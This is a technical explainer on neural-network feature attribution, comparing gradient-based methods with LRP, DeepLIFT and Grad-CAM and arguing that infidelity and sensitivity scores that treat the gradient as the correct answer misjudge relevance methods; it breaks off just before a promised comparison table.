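# Sensitivity and correctness scores for gradient explanations, and why they do not carry over to LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM

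## What gradient methods and relevance methods compute

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine learning model. A method takes one input and one output of the model and returns a number for each input feature that represents how much the feature mattered to that output. In a photograph, the features are usually pixels, and people view the attribution as a heatmap over the picture. In a loan application, the features might be income, age and existing debt. Researchers have published dozens of these methods over the last decade or so, and the methods often disagree. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the features were ranked identically).

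Nobody has the correct explanation of a large network to compare against, so some correctness scores compare explanations with the network's gradient instead. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes by a very small amount. This comparison is reasonable for methods designed to estimate the gradient. But several well-known methods are designed to compute something else, and a low score for one of them can mean that it computed what its designers intended.

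### The network, the output and the baseline

A trained neural network is a function with fixed weights. It maps an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_N)$ to a list of scores, one per class if the network is a classifier. An attribution concerns one of those scores, usually that of the predicted class or the correct class. Below, $f(x)$ stands for that score.

Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, called the bias, and passes the result $z$ through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0, z)$. Its slope is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative, so a unit with negative $z$ blocks the gradient. This causes much of the trouble with using gradients as explanations.

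Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input against which to compare the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies this by how people assign blame. When people hold a cause responsible for an outcome, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. The paper represents absence with a black image for image models and an all-zero word vector for text models. It also recommends choosing a baseline whose score is near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the output itself.

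The choice of baseline affects the scores. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a photograph of a black camera. If the baseline is black, the camera's black pixels do not differ from it, so a method that multiplies by that difference must give them a score of zero, although they very likely helped the network to recognise a camera.

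### Gradient methods

The plain gradient attributes to feature $i$ the partial derivative of the output:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + \delta e_i) - f(x)}{\delta}, \quad \delta \text{ small},$$

where $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The right-hand side is the experiment one would do by hand. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a cat picture whose "cat" score drops from 96.5% to 96.4% after a minimal change to one pixel; divide the drop by the size of the change and the result is approximately the gradient for that pixel. Doing this for every pixel would take one run of the network per pixel, plus one for the original. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains networks, delivers all the derivatives in one forward and one backward pass. Plots of these derivatives go by the name of saliency maps or sensitivity maps, often with the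 sign dropped, which hides whether a feature pushed the score up or down.

Saliency maps of image classifiers tend to look noisy. SmoothGrad deals with this by averaging the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right], \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Sarpong and Commey point out that this signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the network. The variant that averages absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

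According to Mucsányi and colleagues, the gradient is correct in the sense that it gives the true rate of change in the network's score for independent, infinitely small changes to each pixel, but this does not mean that it lists the true causes of the prediction. They also find the question the gradient answers rather artificial, since few people want to know why a network gave a picture this score compared with its score on an almost identical picture.

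A one-variable example from Sundararajan and colleagues makes the gap concrete. Let

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, although $x$ is the only variable there is and the output went from 0 to 1 because of it. The derivative is perfectly accurate. It is just a poor account of where the 1 came from.

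Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The idea of multiplying the gradient by the input comes from linear models, where practitioners have long multiplied each coefficient by its feature value to see what drove a prediction. This does not help in the flat example, because the gradient is 0 and so the product $2 \times 0$ is also 0.

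Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, does help. It walks in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

For the flat example the slope is 1 on the first half of the walk and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2, the distance is 2, and the attribution comes to 1, which is the whole change in the output. This is no accident. Along the line, $f$ changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \partial f / \partial x_i$, and integrating that rate from one end to the other gives

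$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough.

Gradient times input is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, except that it uses only the gradient at the input instead of averaging gradients along the path from the baseline. It is therefore not complete in general. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, each attribution is 1, so they sum to 2 while the output is 1. Sarpong and Commey's survey states that completeness holds for gradient times input only when $f$ is linear, which is slightly too strict. In a ReLU network with no biases, scaling the input by any positive factor scales the output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the path from zero to $x$. Gradient times input then equals Integrated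 Gradients with a zero baseline and is complete.

### Relevance methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until each input feature has a share. DeepLIFT attributes the difference between the output for the input and the output for a baseline, using the change in each unit's activation between the two. Grad-CAM, which applies to convolutional image networks, weights the feature maps of a late layer by the gradient of the class score with respect to those maps, then sums them into a coarse map of the regions that favoured the class.

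Grad-CAM uses true gradients, but it takes them with respect to internal activations, and none of its output values is the derivative with respect to a pixel. LRP and DeepLIFT attributions are shares of an output, whereas a derivative is a rate of change. On some networks, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same values as these attributions, which is one reason people confuse the two.

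### Local and global attributions

The most useful vocabulary for this difference comes from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A local attribution, in their terms, describes how the output changes under infinitesimally small changes around the input. A global attribution describes the effect of a feature on the output relative to a baseline. (The words have another use as well: any explanation of a single prediction is a "local explanation", as opposed to an explanation of the model as a whole. In that sense everything in this section is local.)

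Gradient methods can be local or global. The plain gradient is local, and SmoothGrad is nearly so because it averages gradients over a small neighbourhood. Ancona and colleagues class gradient times input and Integrated Gradients as global, along with the relevance methods LRP and DeepLIFT. They left Grad-CAM out of their comparison because it works only for one type of network. A score that compares an attribution directly with the derivative will therefore suit some gradient methods better than others.

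Their illustration is a model that predicts total capital in ten years, $C$, from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\, x_1 + 10\, x_2.$$

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10. One can read them off without knowing how much money is in either investment, and they settle where an extra dollar should go: into the second, which returns almost ten times as much. Now suppose the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 dollars into the second. The model predicts 115,000 dollars. With a baseline of no investment at all, the first contributed $1.05 \times 100{,}000 = 105{,}000$ dollars and the second $10 \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}000$. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second, a slip, as its own total requires 10,000.)

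| | Investment 1 | Investment 2 | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount invested, dollars | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Local attribution, dollars returned per extra dollar | 1.05 | 10 | 2 |
| Global attribution, dollars of the final capital | 105,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

The two rankings are opposite, and both are correct. The first list is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, and the second for accounting for the 115,000 dollars. Grading the second list by its rank agreement with the first would give it −1, the lowest possible score, even though it contains no errors.

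In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so multiplying it by a feature's distance from the baseline gives the feature's contribution exactly, and all the global methods that Ancona and colleagues analysed return the same answer. Slopes and contributions can still differ, as in the investment model, which is linear but whose two lists disagree sharply. Ancona and colleagues are therefore a little loose when they write that the local and global tasks converge for linear models, as are Mucsányi and colleagues when they treat the distinction as vanishing. In a nonlinear network, multiplying slope by distance can fail to give the contribution. For example, with the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, it can give 0 when the contribution is 1.

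Units are a quick way to tell the two kinds of number apart. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of explanation methods in the earth sciences, uses "sensitivity" for quantities in units of output per unit of input and "attribution" for quantities in units of output. The investment model shows why this matters for rankings. Measuring the second investment in thousands of dollars raises its derivative from 10 to 10,000 but leaves its contribution at 10,000 dollars. The study's example is $Y = \sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$. At $X_1 = X_2 = 0$, the derivatives are 1 and 0, so only $X_1$ matters by the local reading. The terms themselves are 0 and 1, so only $X_2$ matters if each term counts as its variable's contribution.

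That last reading measures contributions relative to an output of zero. Relative to an all-zero baseline input, both contributions would be 0 because the input equals the baseline. Unlike the derivative, global attributions always depend on a reference point in this way. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. From the baseline $(1, 0)$, only the second feature changes, so it receives 1 and the first receives 0. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and each attribution is valid for its own baseline. A claim such as "feature 1 contributed half" is therefore neither true nor false unless the baseline is specified.

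Ancona and colleagues think that people usually want the global reading from an explanation, and that the local reading suits tasks such as constructing adversarial examples, where the goal is to find the smallest input change that disrupts the output. The global reading does seem right for explaining why a score is as high as it is. But a loan applicant who wants to know which small change would help most is asking a local question, and the derivative is a better starting point for answering it.

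### What "sensitivity" refers to

The word "sensitivity" also causes confusion. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) review the mathematical definitions in this literature and complain that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They distinguish the sensitivity of a model, which is how much its output changes with the input, from the sensitivity of an explanation, which is how much the explanation changes with the input. The two are connected, since a faithful explanation of a quickly changing function may itself have to change quickly, but an explanation can also change much more abruptly than the model's output.

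Some senses of sensitivity reward an explanation for changing and others penalize it. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input moves within a small radius. Lower values count as better. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for document-reading models, still uses it as a measure of robustness and estimates it by adding random noise to the input. An explanation that never changes gets a perfect value, as the 2019 paper notes, but it would fail a test that replaces the trained weights with random ones, where the explanation should change a great deal.

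The table lists the main senses of "sensitivity". Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Sensitivity(a) and Sensitivity(b) as axioms. The plain gradient violates Sensitivity(a) in the example above where the function is flat. Ancona and colleagues introduced Sensitivity-n.

| Term | What it compares | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| The derivative, as in "sensitivity map" | The output at $x$ with the output a tiny step away | None; it measures the model |
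| Sensitivity(a) | The change in output between an input and a baseline that differ in one feature, with that feature's attribution | A nonzero attribution whenever the output changes |
| Sensitivity(b) | Whether the function depends on a feature at all, with that feature's attribution | Zero if there is no dependence |
| Sensitivity-n | The summed attributions of $n$ features, with the change in output on removing those features | Equality for every set of $n$ features |
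| Max-sensitivity | The explanation at $x$ with explanations at inputs within a small radius | A small difference |
| Response to changed weights | The explanation from the trained network with the explanation from the same network after randomising its weights | A large difference |

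## Scores that treat the gradient as the correct answer

One can test an attribution without knowing the correct explanation by using it to predict how much the output will move when the input changes, then running the network and comparing. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) introduced a score based on this test, called infidelity. The result depends heavily on which input changes one tries. The gradient is the right answer by construction for very small changes, but it is usually wrong when the change goes all the way to the baseline.

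### Infidelity

For an attribution $\phi = (\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_N)$ of the output $f(x)$, the definition is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Big(\sum_i I_i \phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\right].$$

Here $I$ is the perturbation, a list with one number per feature, which the tester subtracts from the input to get $x - I$. The term $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the actual drop in the network's output. The sum $\sum_i I_i \phi_i$ is the drop that the attribution predicts if each $\phi_i$ is a slope and the model is linear. Squaring the difference keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling, and $\mathbb{E}_I$ averages over perturbations drawn from a distribution the tester chooses. A perfect score is zero. Yeh and colleagues estimated the average from 1,000 sampled perturbations per input.

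For the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the perturbation determines whether the gradient $(1, 1)$ or the attribution $(1/2, 1/2)$ better predicts the change in output. Lowering the first feature by 0.1 reduces the output by 0.1. The gradient predicts this exactly, while the attribution predicts a drop of 0.05. Lowering both features by 1 reduces the output from 1 to 0, which matches the attribution's prediction, but the gradient predicts a drop of 2.

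It helps to notice that infidelity is the mean squared error of a linear regression without an intercept. The perturbations are the predictors, the drops in output are the outcomes, and the attributions are the coefficients. The attribution with the lowest infidelity is then the ordinary least-squares solution,

$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I\,\big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\big],$$

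provided that the perturbations vary enough for the inverse to exist. Yeh and colleagues write the same formula in terms of gradients averaged along the line from $x - I$ to $x$, and describe it as a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. The formula contains nothing except the model, the input and the distribution of $I$. So whoever picks the distribution has also picked the winner, before scoring any method.

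### Very small perturbations

Suppose the perturbation is independent Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$ for each feature. If $f$ is smooth near $x$, then

$$f(x) - f(x - I) = \sum_i I_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} + R(I),$$

where the remainder $R(I)$ is about the size of the squared length of $I$. Write $d_i = \phi_i - \partial f(x) / \partial x_i$ for the gap between the attribution and the gradient. The error inside the square becomes $\sum_i I_i d_i - R(I)$. The average square of its main part is

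$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i I_i d_i\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_i \sum_j d_i d_j\, \mathbb{E}[I_i I_j] = s^2 \sum_i d_i^2,$$

because $\mathbb{E}[I_i I_j]$ is $s^2$ when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The terms that contain $R$ shrink faster than $s^2$, which leaves

$$\frac{\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)}{s^2} \;\to\; \sum_i \left(\phi_i - \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 \quad \text{as } s \to 0.$$

Infidelity must be divided by $s^2$ because, as the noise shrinks to zero, the output stops changing and every attribution's infidelity goes to zero. After the division, the limit is the squared distance between the attribution and the gradient, so only the gradient scores zero. Yeh and colleagues reach the same limit by changing one feature at a time by a step that shrinks to zero.

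The result also holds for ReLU networks, even though they are not smooth everywhere. They are piecewise linear, so unless $x$ lies exactly on a boundary between pieces, adding sufficiently small noise almost always leaves the input on the same piece, where the gradient predicts the change in output exactly.

Yeh and colleagues bound the gradient's infidelity in terms of the model's curvature and the size of the perturbations. If the matrix of second derivatives has norm at most $L$ over the region that the perturbations reach, the gradient's infidelity is at most $\frac{L^2}{4}\, \mathbb{E}\|I\|^4$ (the paper gives the looser constant $\frac{1}{2}$). Doubling the size of the perturbations therefore multiplies the bound by 16. If the model has no curvature, the bound is zero, so the gradient has zero infidelity for perturbations of any size.

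With larger Gaussian noise on a curved model, the best attribution is no longer the gradient, but it is a close relative. Integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\big] = s^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(x - I)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

and putting this into the least-squares formula leaves the average gradient over noisy copies of the input. That is SmoothGrad, with the noise level of the method equal to the noise level of the test. A tester who scores with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 will find that SmoothGrad with standard deviation 0.2 is unbeatable, whatever the network.

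Yeh and colleagues use a toy function to show why one might prefer to average gradients over a wide area. Its output rises alternately with two features, $a$ and $b$. At $(20, 11.9)$ the output is 16 and locally depends only on $a$, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$. This gradient predicts that raising $b$ to 15.9 will change nothing, but the output rises to 18. Averaging gradients over a very large area gives about $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly predicts the rise of 2.

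### Why the gradient's perfect score is circular

The small-noise infidelity score is useful to someone who can query a network but not look inside it. They have to estimate derivatives from differences in output, and they can use the score to rank several estimates by how close they are to the true gradient. The score would also catch a bug in the code that computes a gradient.

But a low infidelity score cannot show that the gradient was the right thing to report. The score measures distance to the gradient, so the gradient has the lowest infidelity of any attribution by definition. To conclude that the gradient is therefore the most correct attribution is to assume that correctness means closeness to the gradient. Someone who believes an attribution should divide up the output rather than report slopes will learn nothing from this argument.

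The problem is not peculiar to gradients. In the experiments of Yeh and colleagues, each perturbation had its own favourite:

- On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, they perturbed inputs by jumping to a baseline with noise added. The average infidelity was 4.12 for the gradient, 2.75 for Integrated Gradients and 1.84 for SmoothGrad. An attribution computed to minimise this same score got 0.51.
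- On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they blanked out random squares. The attribution optimised for random squares scored 2.27, and the other methods scored between 5.78 and 16.03.
- They also tried the perturbations that correspond to Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added. SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, came first.

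The paper says its own optimised attributions were expected to win. On the digits, the gradient's infidelity of 4.12 was the second-worst of the seven methods, which shows that the preference for gradients comes from the perturbation and is not built into infidelity itself.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the score can avoid this circularity, and Yeh and colleagues collected some by testing attributions on people. They trained networks to tell birds from frogs on inputs with a picture in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied only on the picture and another only on the caption. Sixteen people looked at attributions and guessed which half the network was using. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity for removing one half, but only 47% to 53% of the time with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which is about chance.

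The study is small, but it is the right kind of evidence because the participants had a question to answer and the researchers could check their answers. It supports removing a half as the perturbation for finding out which half a network relies on, but it does not support using tiny noise for that question or any other.

Using the sum $\sum_i I_i \phi_i$ also means assuming that the attribution is a linear approximation of the model. Subhash and colleagues group infidelity with the scores for explanations that approximate a function, and note that attributions have no natural mapping to function approximation. The tester has to supply one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, similarly note that one can read the same attributions as a prediction of output changes, as a ranking, or as a way to select the few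 most important features. Infidelity, one of the eight criteria they compare, tests only the prediction of output changes.

### A jump to the baseline

Now replace the noise with a single fixed perturbation, the whole difference between the input and the baseline: $I = x - x'$. The perturbed input $x - I$ is then the baseline itself, and there is nothing left to average:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \Big(\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x')\big)\Big)^2.$$

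This is zero exactly when

$$\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

If $a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, the condition is completeness, which Integrated Gradients always meets. Yeh and colleagues list DeepLIFT and LRP as meeting it too, although both do so only under certain conditions on the network. The gradient does not always meet it, and the product $x_1 x_2$ was a counterexample.

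The two tests differ in strictness as well as in which attributions score best. Small noise changes the features independently, so the noise test determines each $\phi_i$. Changing the input to the baseline gives only one equation for $N$ unknowns. In a photograph with 50,000 pixels, an attribution could assign the entire change in output to one pixel and still get a perfect score, so a bad score on the baseline test is more informative than a good one. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore treat completeness as a sanity check that a method's attributions add up to the change in output, and they add other axioms to choose among complete attributions.

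Even complete methods can disagree. For $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with input $(1, 3)$ and a zero baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either seems somewhat subjective.

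### Matching the units

Infidelity multiplies each $\phi_i$ by a change in the input, so $\phi_i$ has to be a slope. If $\phi_i$ is a contribution, which is already in units of output, the score multiplies by the input a second time.

In the investment model, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, the slopes were 1.05 and 10 and the contributions were 105,000 and 10,000 dollars. With noise of one dollar per feature, the slopes get an infidelity of 0, because the model is linear. The contributions get

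$$(105{,}000 - 1.05)^2 + (10{,}000 - 10)^2 \approx 11.1 \text{ billion}.$$

The contributions contain no error. Dividing each one by the amount invested returns 1.05 and 10, and the infidelity drops to 0.

Before computing infidelity in their experiments, Yeh and colleagues rescale each explanation optimally. This makes methods with different overall scales comparable, but if they use one factor for the whole attribution, the rescaling cannot correct a mismatch of units. The best single factor turns 105,000 and 10,000 into about 1.98 and 0.19, with an infidelity of 97.1, compared with 101.1 for an attribution of all zeros. No single factor can correct both values, because the first investment's must be divided by 100,000 and the second's by 1,000.

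The same paper distinguishes local from global explanations and advises comparing them separately. When the perturbation removes a set of features, the paper scores global explanations with a version that needs no conversion. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the perturbation resets feature $i$ to the baseline and 0 otherwise. The predicted drop is then $\sum_i z_i a_i$, the total contribution of the removed features.

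Converting contributions to slopes is less safe than the reverse. If a feature equals its baseline, its contribution and its distance from the baseline are both 0, so dividing one by the other gives an undefined slope. Otherwise, the division gives the average slope between the baseline and the input. On a curved model, this need not match the gradient at $x$, and where the two differ, the explanation would still score worse on the small-noise test despite having the right units.

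### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues start from contributions, and from removing features instead of nudging them. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set $S$ of exactly $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = f(x) - f\big(x_{[S = 0]}\big),$$

where $x_{[S = 0]}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to zero.

When $n = N$, the only set to check is the set of all features. Removing them all gives the zero baseline, so the condition becomes completeness for that baseline. When $n = 1$, each feature's attribution must equal the drop in output when that feature alone is removed. Occlusion satisfies this automatically, because it computes attributions by removing one feature at a time and measuring the drop.

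Infidelity generalises Sensitivity-n. If a tester draws sets of $n$ features at random and uses the version with $z$, infidelity is the average squared amount by which the attribution violates Sensitivity-n. It is zero over all such sets exactly when the attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n.

No attribution can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ on the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. Removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so Sensitivity-1 requires $a_1 = a_2 = 1$. Removing both also takes it from 1 to 0, so Sensitivity-2 requires $a_1 + a_2 = 1$. Gradient times input satisfies the first requirement, and Integrated Gradients satisfies the second. Ancona and colleagues explain that one number per feature leaves too little freedom to represent interactions between features.

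They prove that the methods they study all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. A single method can satisfy it under a weaker condition. For example, the model $x_1^2 + x_2$ is not linear, but its features do not interact. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns $x_1^2$ to the first feature and $x_2$ to the second, which matches the change in output when any set of features is set to zero. Gradient times input fails because it assigns $2x_1^2$ to the first feature. So interaction between features is the general obstacle to satisfying every $n$, and curvature is an obstacle only for some methods.

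A realistic input has too many sets to check them all. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so it has 306,936 pairs and more than $10^{234}$ sets of half the pixels. Ancona and colleagues therefore sample a hundred sets for each $n$ and report the correlation between summed contributions and output drops. Correlation is a more lenient test than the definition, because doubling every contribution would break the equality but leave the correlation unchanged.

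### The two sensitivity axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted all experimental scores because they could not think of a test that separated three possible causes of a poor score: the test's artificial inputs, a faulty model, and a faulty attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, conditions that a method should meet on any model. Two of these are Sensitivity(a), which requires a nonzero attribution when changing one feature from its baseline value changes the output, and Sensitivity(b), which requires zero attribution for a feature that the model ignores.

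The plain gradient satisfies (b), because the derivative with respect to an irrelevant feature is zero everywhere. It violates (a) in the flat example from the previous section, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, where the gradient is 0.

The gradient of 0 is exact for small changes and for some large ones, since the output does not change when the input decreases by less than 1 or increases by any amount. Both forms of infidelity can be calculated for this example, using the Integrated Gradients attribution of 1 divided by the distance of 2 to give a slope of 0.5.

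| Attribution, as a slope | Infidelity, noise with $s = 0.1$ | Infidelity, jump to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: 0 | 0 (to any practical precision) | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients: 1/2 | 0.0025 | 0 |

For a single decrease of length $d$ between 1 and 2, the output drops by $d - 1$. The gradient predicts a drop of 0, and the average slope predicts $d/2$. The gradient's prediction is closer until $d = 4/3$, after which the average slope's is.

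With more than one feature, a flat region can also distort the ranking of features. For example, the model $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 0.1\,x_2$ includes a weak second feature. At the input $(2, 1)$, the output is 1.1, of which the first feature contributes 1, but the gradient is $(0, 0.1)$, which ranks the second feature first. Sundararajan and colleagues blame this effect for gradient maps of photographs that highlight irrelevant features.

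"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also argues that completeness implies Sensitivity(a), since if only one feature changed, its attribution must equal the whole change in output. Strictly, this requires unchanged features to receive zero attribution; otherwise a complete method could assign the change to one of them. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement because it multiplies by each feature's change from the baseline. Completeness does not imply Sensitivity(b), because splitting the change equally among all features is complete but gives attribution to features that the model ignores.

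Axiom (a) does not by itself show that the gradient is a faulty explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution relative to a baseline, which the plain gradient does not use. Their axiom therefore assumes the global reading, just as small-noise infidelity assumes the local one. The gradient correctly shows that a slightly smaller $x$ would not have lowered the output.

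## Why the gradient is the wrong reference for LRP and DeepLIFT

Comparing LRP or DeepLIFT attributions directly with the gradient is the same mistake as comparing the investor's 105,000 dollars with a slope of 1.05. Converting the units completely fixes the comparison for one version of LRP on ReLU networks. Most other versions still differ from the gradient after the conversion because, unlike the gradient, they measure from a reference point.

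### The LRP backward pass

LRP runs an ordinary forward pass and records the activation of every unit. It then gives the target output a relevance equal to its score and every other output a relevance of 0. Working backwards one layer at a time, it splits each unit's relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed into it. The relevance of a lower unit is the sum of the shares it receives. At the input layer, these sums are the attributions.

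Versions of LRP differ in how they split. Let $a_i$ be the activation of a lower unit, $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to unit $j$, and $b_j$ the bias, so that $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$. The simplest rule, LRP-0, splits in proportion to the terms of this sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

A network with a single unit is enough to compare the rules. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$$

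at the point $(2, 1)$. The two terms are 6 and −1, and the output is 5. LRP-0 gives $x_1$ six fifths of the 5, which is 6, and gives $x_2$ minus one fifth, which is −1.

If $z_j$ is close to zero, LRP-0 divides by almost nothing and the shares become enormous. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small constant to the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j.$$

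However, some relevance disappears. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the example gives 5.45 and −0.91, which sum to 4.55 instead of 5. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the rule is the same as LRP-0.

The alpha-1-beta-0 rule ($\alpha_1\beta_0$) ignores negative terms. For activations that are never negative, such as the outputs of ReLUs, it replaces each weight by its positive part $w_{ij}^+ = \max(0, w_{ij})$:

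$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} R_j.$$

In the example, $x_1$ gets all 5 and $x_2$ gets 0.

The gamma rule replaces each weight by $w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+$, which increases the positive weights and leaves the negative ones unchanged. With $\gamma = 1$ the positive weights double, so the terms become 12 and −1, with a sum of 11. The shares are then $5 \times 12/11 = 5.45$ and $5 \times (-1/11) = -0.45$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives LRP-0, and as $\gamma$ grows the result approaches that of $\alpha_1\beta_0$.

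All of these except the epsilon rule distribute the same total of 5, as the conservation principle requires. If there is a bias, LRP-0 assigns it $b_j R_j / z_j$ of the relevance, so the relevance that reaches the input features no longer sums to the output.

The rules differ most on $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 5 to 6, so $x_2$ is evidence against the class, but its score of 0 under $\alpha_1\beta_0$ does not show this. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, require attributions to be nonnegative and acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a model without contradictory evidence.

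### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

DeepLIFT, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), runs the network on both the baseline and the real input, so every unit has two activations and a difference $\Delta$ between them. The contributions of a unit's inputs must sum to that unit's $\Delta$. Over the whole network, this is completeness, which the paper calls "summation-to-delta".

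In a weighted sum, input $i$ contributes $w_i\, \Delta x_i$, and the bias contributes nothing because it is the same in both runs. A nonlinear function $\rho$ has a single input $z$, so the whole change in its output must come from the change in $z$. The Rescale rule therefore uses the ratio of the two changes, which the paper calls a multiplier:

$$m = \frac{\rho(z) - \rho(\bar z)}{z - \bar z},$$

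where $\bar z$ is the value of $z$ in the baseline run. DeepLIFT combines multipliers across layers exactly as backpropagation combines derivatives: it multiplies along each path from a feature to the output and adds up the paths. Multiplying the result by $\Delta x_i$ gives the attribution.

For $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$ with a zero baseline, $z$ and the output both rise from 0 to 5, so the multiplier is 1 and the attributions are 6 and −1, as with LRP-0.

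DeepLIFT and LRP-0 can give different attributions when a unit has a bias. Shrikumar and colleagues use the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, which outputs 1 at $x = 11$. Relative to a zero baseline, the pre-activation $z = x - 10$ has risen by 11 and the output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/11 and DeepLIFT attributes $11 \times 1/11 = 1$ to $x$. LRP-0 attributes 11 to $x$ and −10 to the bias, and gradient times input also attributes 11 to $x$. Shrikumar and colleagues criticize gradient times input because its attribution jumps from 0 to just over 10 at $x = 10$, whereas DeepLIFT's rises continuously from 0.

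DeepLIFT and LRP-0 also differ on the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is flat above $x = 1$. At $x = 2$, DeepLIFT attributes 1 to $x$, the full change from the baseline. LRP-0 attributes 0 to $x$, as the gradient does, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit both DeepLIFT and LRP with avoiding the gradient's failure on such functions. The hidden unit outputs 0 at $x = 2$, so it receives no relevance to pass on to $x$, and all of the relevance goes to the constant 1.

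### The gradient's rank depends on the reference

The table gives two scores for each attribution of $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$ at $(2, 1)$. The first is its squared distance from the gradient. The second is the sum of squared errors when the attribution is used to predict how the output changes as features are set to zero. Zeroing $x_1$ lowers the output by 5, zeroing $x_2$ raises it by 1, and zeroing both lowers it by 5.

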